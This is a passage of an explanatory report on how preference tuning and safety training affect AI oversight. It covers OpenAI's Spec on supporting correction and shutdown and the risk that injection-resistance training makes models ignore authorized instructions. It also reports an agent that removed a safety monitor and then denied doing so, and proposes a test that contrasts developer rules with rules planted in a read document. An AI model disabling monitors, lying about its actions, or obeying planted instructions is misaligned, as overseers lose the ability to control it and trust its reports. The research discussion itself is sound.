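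Training against such attacks could also affect how a model responds to legitimate requests, just as the one-sided CDEval training affected responses to explicit instructions. A model trained to ignore suspicious instructions might start to ignore unusual but authorized ones. Training on examples of both kinds should reduce the risk, much as recognition training worked by covering both sides. OpenAI acknowledges that no training can cover every case and that models sometimes generalize in ways it didn't intend.

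Under a new section of the October Spec, models should support oversight, correction and shutdown, and report signs that oversight has failed. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) adds that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The incident shows that stating a rule doesn't guarantee compliance, but it isn't evidence that preference tuning caused the agent's behavior.

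Prompts also can't stop someone who has a model's weights from retraining it, whatever chain of command the model follows. Evidence suggests that retraining on a small dataset can undo some safety training.

Dierking and colleagues measured whether models follow instructions, Betley and colleagues measured bias, and Slama and colleagues measured advice. A direct test of the effect on oversight would instead take versions of one model from before and after preference tuning and give each a set of new rules that conflict with its defaults. Each rule would come from the developer in half the trials and from a document the model was reading in the other half. A version would pass on a rule only if it followed the rule when it came from the developer and ignored it when it came from the document, so a model that obeyed everything and a model that never changed would both score zero.
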